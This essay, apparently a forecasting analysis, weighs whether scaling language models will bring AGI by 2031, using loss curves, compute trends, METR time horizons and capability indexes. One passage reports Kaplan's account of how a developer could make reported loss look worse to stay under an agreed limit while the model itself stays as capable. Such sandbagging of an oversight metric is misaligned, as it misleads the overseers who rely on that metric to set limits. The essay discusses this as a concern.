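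OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for the change. When a tokenizer packs more characters into each token, the model makes fewer but harder predictions. If the new one produces 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a loss of 0.904 per new token is equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95, or 0.86, per old token. GPT-4o would then be a clearly better predictor than GPT-4, but the published figures wouldn't show it. Correcting for the switch would make the flat years less flat and the acceleration less than sevenfold, but it couldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte of text instead, which avoids the problem.

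Nobody knows the floor either, and how much progress the fall in loss represents depends heavily on it. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss dropped from 0.904 to 0.761. If the floor is 0.40, this drop removed 28% of the avoidable loss, which would take about 6.5 times as much effective compute with the exponent from the DeepMind data. If the floor is 0.65, it removed 56%, which would take about 100 times as much. The true exponent for OpenAI's code is probably different, but whatever its exact value, a higher floor makes the 2026 models more impressive and leaves less room for the loss to fall further. OpenAI makes a similar point, and expects small gains near the floor to bring large gains in intelligence.

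The best independent evidence comes from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and 机器之心 lists the values:

| Base model | Loss on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
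| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

Each company uses its own test data and units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

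机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as dropping sharply in 2026, but the figures for released models only weakly support this. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then by 0.013 in the seven months to Fable 5.2, which is also about 0.02 a year. (机器之心 puts Fable 5.2's release in September, which would make the rate about 0.03, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.) The recent rate doubles only if the unreleased model is used as the endpoint, which isn't a fair comparison because an internal model appears on the chart months before it would have reached customers. An acceleration could still have begun between early 2025 and April 2026. Techkoll reports that METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the difference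 may arise because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

Two companies with different data have both seen their models' losses fall to new lows, which supports the premise much more than either curve alone. The sevenfold acceleration comes only from OpenAI's curve, and some of it is probably recovery from a bad period.

Kaplan also described ways to change a model's reported loss without changing the quality of the final product. According to 机器之心, a developer could change how the size of the weight adjustments tapers off at the end of training, add a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. Each can make the reported loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan was concerned that companies would do this to stay under an agreed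 limit. But ordinary changes in training practice could have similar effects by accident, and could contribute to both flat stretches and sudden drops in the loss.

Two indexes that combine many tests of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching break in early 2026. This also supports Ord's worry, since one would expect no break if the acceleration were an artefact. Three METR researchers offered another possible explanation on 5 December. In Techkoll's summary, models also differ in how well they use long written-out answers, and OpenAI's earlier models may have gained mainly in this respect while their base models did not improve. The indexes would then have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

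### How much further training can grow

Loss seems to be falling with less raw compute than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on the day of Kaplan's post that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including models that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the progress.

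When a company reaches a record low loss without a record amount of compute, the size of the run can't be the main reason. Such a result makes the narrow reading of "scaling alone" less plausible, but it supports the broad reading, because known methods are producing better results from the same computers.

Some of the improvement attributed to methods comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and text collections, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training techniques cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That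 is slower than the 2.7-fold a year reported in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they give two reasons the result may not hold for big models. Careful filtering probably helps small models more, because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. Also, many improvements in model design don't save compute in small runs but keep very large ones from breaking down.

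The supply of computing power is still growing fast, though more slowly than before. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. If this continued, annual supply would be about 16 times larger by the end of 2029 and almost 100 times larger by the end of 2031. That is too slow to return to the earlier pace of releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years. You told Transformer that this pace would take a tenfold increase in capacity each year, which he considers unrealistic, and that even releasing such a model every three years would take an ambitious fivefold annual increase.

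The largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of power for its computers in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A recent Nvidia processor performs at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws nearly two kilowatts, including its share of the server. By a rough calculation, 946 megawatts of these processors at 40% utilisation could carry out a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. You had estimated that no company would do a pretraining run of even 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The hardware for much larger runs therefore exists in at least one place, though no one is known to have used it that way. A site ten times larger is possible but would be slow to build, and it would draw about 2% of average US electricity consumption.

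In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, given limits on power, chips, data and the time signals take to travel between processors. Power and chip supply were the tightest limits. Such a run would use 2,000 times as much compute as one of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the DeepMind exponent held over that range, the increase would remove about three-quarters of the avoidable loss.

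**Data.** That estimate looks less secure because the training run may need more text than is available. With the corrected constants, the best use of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is to train a model with 50 trillion parameters on about 670 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

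The shortage could come earlier because developers depart from the loss-minimising formula, training smaller models on more text so that the models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han say frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by this standard. If that means a hundred times as many tokens per parameter, a run of only 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 500 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion.

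Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, add images and video, or have models write new training text. Patel and Han point out that repeating a small, heavily filtered collection dozens of times works worse than using a larger, less selective one. They didn't test text written by models. They write that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if such text turns out to have limited benefits, though they see no particular reason to expect this. The 2026 losses suggest that the shortage of text hasn't hurt prediction yet. But OpenAI measured its loss on code. Developers can generate unlimited new code and run it to see whether it works, so OpenAI's loss could keep falling for some time after progress on ordinary prose had stopped.

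**Money.** *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

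Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, so their spending would grow about 1.8 times in a year. Four more years at the same rate would bring annual spending to $7.8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. Investors won't pay for this unless AI earns far more than it does today, so the growth rate will almost certainly fall before then.

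Finally, developers may choose to stop. Pachocki proposed that they agree not to train models below certain levels of loss until humans can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In late November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks for similar reasons. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast for 2031, but an agreed limit of, say, 0.70 could keep the loss from falling further for years, even if chips, power and data were plentiful. Any estimate of the first premise's probability has to account for the chance of such a limit.

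### Why the years before 2030 may matter most

Spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy for long, and some forecasters conclude that AGI will arrive either during the present build-up or much later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, summarized this view as "this decade or bust" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In his account, AI has progressed quickly because companies went from spending thousands of dollars on a training run to spending billions, chip designers adapted their products to AI, and a small research field became a huge one. Each of these changes can happen only once, and when they are complete, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve and the economy expands.

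The slowdown would be quick but not sudden. Suppose sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030 and then stay level, and no old chips are retired. Total installed computing power would grow 2.5-fold in 2030, 1.6-fold in 2031, 1.4-fold in 2032 and 1.3-fold in 2033.

Slower improvement in methods would make the difference larger. If compute grows 2.5-fold and efficiency 2.7-fold a year, effective compute increases tenfold in about 14 months. If the rates fall to 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold, the same increase takes almost three and a half years. The two rates could well fall together, because researchers need computers to test their ideas and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that much of the measured gain in efficiency grows with the size of the training run.

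The chance of AGI per year should therefore peak during the build-up. If it is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030 and 3% in each year after that, the probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is 34%, and the following ten years add only 17 percentage points. The median date is late 2039, although each year from 2027 to 2030 is more likely than any later year. Someone who assumed 10% in every year would agree with this forecast through 2030 but have a median of mid-2033, six years earlier.

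The argument that AGI will arrive either "soon or much later" does not show that AGI before 2030 is likely. Someone who puts the probability of AGI by then at 5% can accept it, and so can someone who puts it at 60%. Supporting the higher number requires evidence about what the models can do.

Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the claim that the alternative is "much later". If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest possible run doesn't currently limit progress. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks rising research productivity might let a developer stay at the frontier without ever using more than that for a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, generating training text with models and reinforcement learning all use it. A slowdown in chip supply would therefore still slow progress, though how much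 depends on whether AI systems can do enough of the research to compensate.

The date of the slowdown also depends on the technology. Companies will keep building as long as they earn enough from what they have built, and the models most likely to earn several trillion dollars a year are those that can do a large share of human work. If AI comes close to AGI in 2029 without reaching it, investors will probably fund further growth into the 2030s. If the models have stopped improving by then, spending could fall, ending the fast growth well before physical limits would.

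## Whether better prediction brings general ability

A lower loss matters for AGI only if models gain abilities as the loss falls. The argument's second premise is that they do, and fast enough to matter by 2031. Nobody has a formula for predicting a model's abilities from its loss, so most of the evidence comes from tests of finished models. Those models' skills also depend on post-training and test-time compute.

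### Why prediction might teach skills

Branwen argued that to keep getting better at predicting text, a model has to learn what determines the text. For example, suppose the training text contains many multiplications of six-digit numbers. About 800 billion such problems exist, more than four times the number of parameters in GPT-3, so a model of that size can't memorise the answers. To predict the digits after the equals sign, it has to learn a way of multiplying. Similarly, the next move in a chess record depends on the position on the board, and the next line of a witness's testimony depends on what the witness saw and wants to hide.

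The loss is an average over all tokens, so a rare skill barely affects it. Suppose a long multiplication problem appears once in every ten million tokens, and a model that can't multiply guesses ten of the digits in each answer at random. Each guess adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the total loss, so each problem adds about 23. Averaged over ten million tokens, that is 0.0000023, so learning to multiply would lower the loss by far too little for anyone to notice. Learning the exact wording of the copyright notices in computer files might lower it a thousand times as much without making the model any more useful. Two models with the same loss can therefore have quite different abilities.

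Abilities can also appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who knew the accuracy per step at each loss could forecast the jump, but nobody knows this for most skills. OpenAI's Pachocki connected a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics only after a model had produced the mathematics.

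### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters therefore measure ability directly as well, and their best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, using software tools, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to these scores, which one can write as

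P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives 50% for any k.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. The author and investor Ramez Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Those two values imply k = 1, so the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The model would then complete 94% of 1-hour tasks, 67% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

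The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and models that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do. The comparison is with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code would often need much less time.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The value for Mythos Preview comes from Marcus, and the value for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

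| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The values for 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few harder ones to find its limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

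Measured human completion times are also scarce for long tasks. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents results from a new collection with far longer tasks. Faisal reports that most of the human times in that collection are also estimates.

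METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. For models released since 2024, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, and METR's November figure is 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

### What the trend could mean

*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

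- Models could reach the top of METR's and Epoch AI's tests without being AGI.
- The 3.5-month doubling is temporary and will slow significantly in 2026 or 2027.
- AGI is on course to arrive in the late 2020s.

The post forecast a slowdown as the most likely outcome. Developers had been increasing the compute for reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of their budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown so far, but the forecast runs until the end of 2027.

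The 50% horizon could also reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, before a 2031 deadline even if progress slowed. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, it would get there in spring 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and around the end of 2029 if it returned to doubling every seven months. A forecaster who accepts the slower trend but still doubts AGI by 2031 must think that the tests leave out something AGI needs.

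Mythos Preview came close to the limit of METR's older collection of tasks in the spring, but that didn't settle whether the model was AGI. Models could reach the limit of the new, longer tasks in the same way.

### Evidence that ability is broad

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one number. Epoch AI gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that make a logistic curve best fit the results. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. The zero is arbitrary, so a model that scores 170 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 85, and the size of a point depends on the assumption that every test follows the same type of curve.

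GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November. GPT-6.2 Astra matches that record, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Epoch found in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. OpenAI's in-house version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site ixbt.

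Naam notes that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a rise of about five ECI points. At fourteen points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. The two measures show much the same trend on different scales, so the index rises in a straight line while the time-horizon graph curves sharply upward. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both depend heavily on well-defined tests with automatic scoring, and developers train models on similar problems.

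Mathematics offers a check on whether models have merely learned to pass such tests. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take experts hours or days. The best models solved about 10% of them at the start of 2025 and about 25% by that October, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported. In 2026 models went on to solve problems whose answers nobody knew:

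- OpenAI's agents showed in September that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a dispute over whether OpenAI had built on the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.
- In October OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly better approximations are out of reach of fast algorithms, unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction.
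- The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slow certain logic problems must be to solve, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).
- In November Claude and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

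No model could have memorised these answers. At least in mathematics, they rule out the view that language models only recombine solutions they have seen. But they are evidence of deep ability in one kind of work, and AGI also requires ability across many kinds.

Some of Fable 5.2's abilities are in unexpected areas. It solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model also beat most of the AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says its robot skills extend to tasks it was not explicitly trained on.

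The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary employment. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge their work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are both only two months older.

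In May, Marcus guessed that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. He may well have been right about that model. But he used the guess to argue that AI could replace few whole jobs for now, and the leading score has since passed 40%. Fable 5.2 still does worse than the professional on most projects. Each project also comes with a written brief, so the AI doesn't have to find out what the client wants.

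### Where strong models still fail

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers designed to find where models do badly. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

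Compounding errors can explain much of that drop. A model with a 3% error rate, making its mistakes independently, would get all of five tries right 86% of the time. But long jobs contain hundreds of steps, and at the same error rate the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is only about 5%. People make mistakes too, but they can still hold jobs because they notice most of them. An AI's ability to find and fix its own mistakes therefore matters more for AGI than its score on one question.

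Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text questions, since a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the misreading. This is a problem for the broad reading of scaling, because test-time compute is one of its three sources of progress and vision is one of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. But few answers are wrong on any single try, and nothing in the results suggests that better training on images would fail to reduce the errors.

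Programming has a different gap, between work that passes its tests and work that people want. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real faults in open-source software, and a model gets credit for a repair if the project's automated tests pass. In March 2026 METR asked the projects' maintainers to review such repairs, and according to METR's *Notes*, they would have rejected roughly half of the ones that passed. METR adds that better prompting or human feedback might have improved the result, so it doesn't show the best the models could do. In other follow-up work, METR found that agents also score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

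### Objections to the time-horizon graph

The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects, among other things, that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people or competing agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that only the AI changes. METR listed these differences itself and scored each task for messiness. In its original paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result.

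METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work. But the 30% figure describes models from early 2025 or earlier, so it can't show how today's models handle messy tasks. Data from inside AI companies, discussed below, are better evidence.

Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 families of tasks in HCAST, the set that supplied most of METR's tasks. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers would raise a model's measured horizon by an unknown amount. They could explain part of the trend but are unlikely to explain all of it, since the same companies' models were soon solving mathematical problems with no known solution.

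His most serious objection is to the human completion times, on which the vertical axis depends. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness. But it also paid bonuses for speed, and leaving out failed attempts probably made hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long, because the engineers were new to each task.

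An error by a constant factor would hardly change a forecast. If every human completion time were double the true value, the true horizon would be half the published one, and the trend would reach any given horizon 3.6 months later. Even a tenfold error would delay it by only about a year. An error that grew with the length of the task would matter more, because it would change the doubling time. METR can't rule this out while the times for most of its long tasks are estimated rather than measured.

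Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, since the main weakness of these systems has been unreliability. The horizon at 80% success is shorter but has grown at a similar rate, which partly addresses his objection. Horizons at higher success rates have to be extrapolated. On the curve with k = 1, a 16-hour horizon at 50% success becomes 51 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend but doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

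Whether a 50% success rate is enough depends on how hard it is to check the work. A programmer who can run a test suite in a minute loses little when an attempt fails, but a hospital can't rely on prescriptions that are wrong half the time. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon stayed near the earlier trend while its 50% horizon jumped above it, which suggests that some of the early-2026 surge was noise or didn't extend to dependable work.

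In 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the quality of METR's problems but calls the premise flawed. One of the problems, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours on average. A task may take people a long time for reasons that have little to do with what makes it hard for a machine.

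In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore always complete one task and always fail another that takes people just as long. The time a task takes people still predicts average success well enough for METR to fit a curve, but an employer can't tell from a 40-hour horizon which 40-hour tasks the model can do.

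The graph also covers mostly software tasks. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These gaps affect the date of AGI, because a field where horizons are a thousand times shorter than in software needs ten doublings to reach software's current level, or three years at 3.6 months each.

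Marcus compares people who extend the time-horizon curve to parents who expect a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doing so until college. Exponential growth does end, as he says, so the comparison is a good reason to distrust a forecast for 2040. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that reaches only 2028 or 2029, because the horizon has already doubled about 16 times, from two seconds to a working week, and fewer than six more doublings would take it to a working year.

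### From checkable to uncheckable work

Anson Ho asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (May 2025) why models with time horizons of about an hour hadn't automated most hour-long work. One possible reason is that progress depends on being able to check answers. Post-training relies on programs to score a model's attempts, but a program can't easily score a choice of research direction, whose value may not be clear for years.

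A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. With 500 attempts and a program that recognises valid proofs, it will succeed 99% of the time. If it also produces a good business strategy in 1% of its attempts, but nobody can recognise a good one, more attempts won't improve the 1% chance of choosing one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Such a search is worthwhile only if something can pick out the right answer.

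METR tested this directly in its November report by adding tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use. In another, they graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. However, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement seems to be improving from a low level. METR's Matt Putz expects the rate of improvement to remain hard to establish, partly because there are few judgement tasks.

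The Remote Labor Index is more encouraging. Its evaluators compare finished work with a professional's, which no simple program could do. The best result rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which should not have happened if training improved only what software can score. Some of that gain probably comes from better coding and use of software tools, which many freelance projects need. But transfer would look like this in practice, with an agent learning to plan, use tools and correct errors on problems with known answers, and then doing the same on problems without them.

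OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on real work, based on how OpenAI's researchers used coding agents. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports completion rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

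Communication ranked above code, even though a program can check code more easily. This may be because the communication tasks were easier or shorter, or because messages were judged more leniently than programs. Still, the ranking suggests that a task's size and complexity matter as much as whether a program can check it.

OpenAI also reported success rates by task length. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling time of roughly five months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The October horizon is about an eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks, which is a working week.

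Naam prefers to compare 80% horizons, which he estimates at 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and nine minutes for Google's. Extrapolating from the ECI and METR's graph gives values 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly six to nine hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The curves fitted above support this finding. Extending them to 80% success gives a horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, so agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long jobs but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

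*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the tasks they gave agents as the models improved. If researchers now assign harder or vaguer tasks, the agents' success rate understates their progress.

For the second premise, the rate of growth matters more than the present gap. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks kept doubling every five months, it would reach a full working year in late 2030, two to three years later than on METR's tasks but still inside the window. If the 80% horizon kept growing as slowly as it has this year, it would be roughly two hours at the end of 2031. Both projections are based on two months of data from one company, and the data cover research work, which is closer to the models' strengths than most jobs are.

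## Abilities that scaling may not supply

The third premise is that AGI requires no ability beyond the reach of scaled language models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, had 24 experienced researchers assess the field and published their report in March 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, the researchers thought AI systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, lacked a structured memory of past episodes, and had large gaps in reasoning about causes and in dealing with the physical world. Parts of that list are now out of date, but others still describe the models of December 2026 quite well.

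### What critics mean when they say scaling won't work

A critic who says that scaling won't supply some ability could be making any of three claims:

- Scaling cannot work in principle. No amount of this kind of training would ever produce the ability. A single scaled model that has the ability refutes this.
- Scaling is too inefficient to work in time. The ability would come eventually, but only with more data or computation than developers can get by 2031. One success doesn't refute this, because what matters is how fast the ability improves and what it costs.
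- Scaling works only with additions. A language model can be part of an AGI, but someone has to add a component or a way of learning that it lacks.

People often treat different objections to scaling as the same, although they lead to different forecasts. Anyone who thinks scaling can't work in principle should give it a near-zero probability of producing AGI by any date. Someone who thinks it is too inefficient could give it 5% by 2031 and 60% by 2045. Someone who thinks scaling needs additions might still expect AGI by 2031, if they expect somebody to find those additions soon.

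Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, points out in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that researchers inside AI companies don't see their work as just increasing scale. She describes a long history of small and medium-sized improvements, and counts even the transformer as a big improvement rather than a new paradigm. Hardly anyone, then, disputes that scaling needs additions of some kind. The disagreement is over critics' claims that it needs specific additions that nobody yet knows how to make.

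### Learning from few examples

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to acquire a skill. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, treats sample efficiency as the core of intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this standard, a model that learned 10,000 skills from enormous numbers of examples might be no closer to AGI than one that learned a hundred.

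Language models need enormous amounts of data. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the text used to pretrain a large model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Sutskever concluded that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research, meaning that scaling needs an addition that nobody had yet found.

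Part of the reply is that larger models need fewer training examples to reach the same loss, as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a handful of examples in its input. Chollet's puzzles test this kind of learning from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "objects fall as if pulled by gravity", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

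For four years, scores on the puzzles supported Chollet's view. Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version, rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that o3 showed an ability, not seen before in GPT models, to adapt to new tasks.

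According to SemiAnalysis, o3 used the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, post-training and test-time compute raised one pretrained network's score from 5% to 75.7%, though some of the gain came from OpenAI training o3 on the public practice puzzles. Chollet was therefore right about larger pretraining runs on their own, but post-training and test-time compute, which the broad reading also includes, supplied most of the missing ability.

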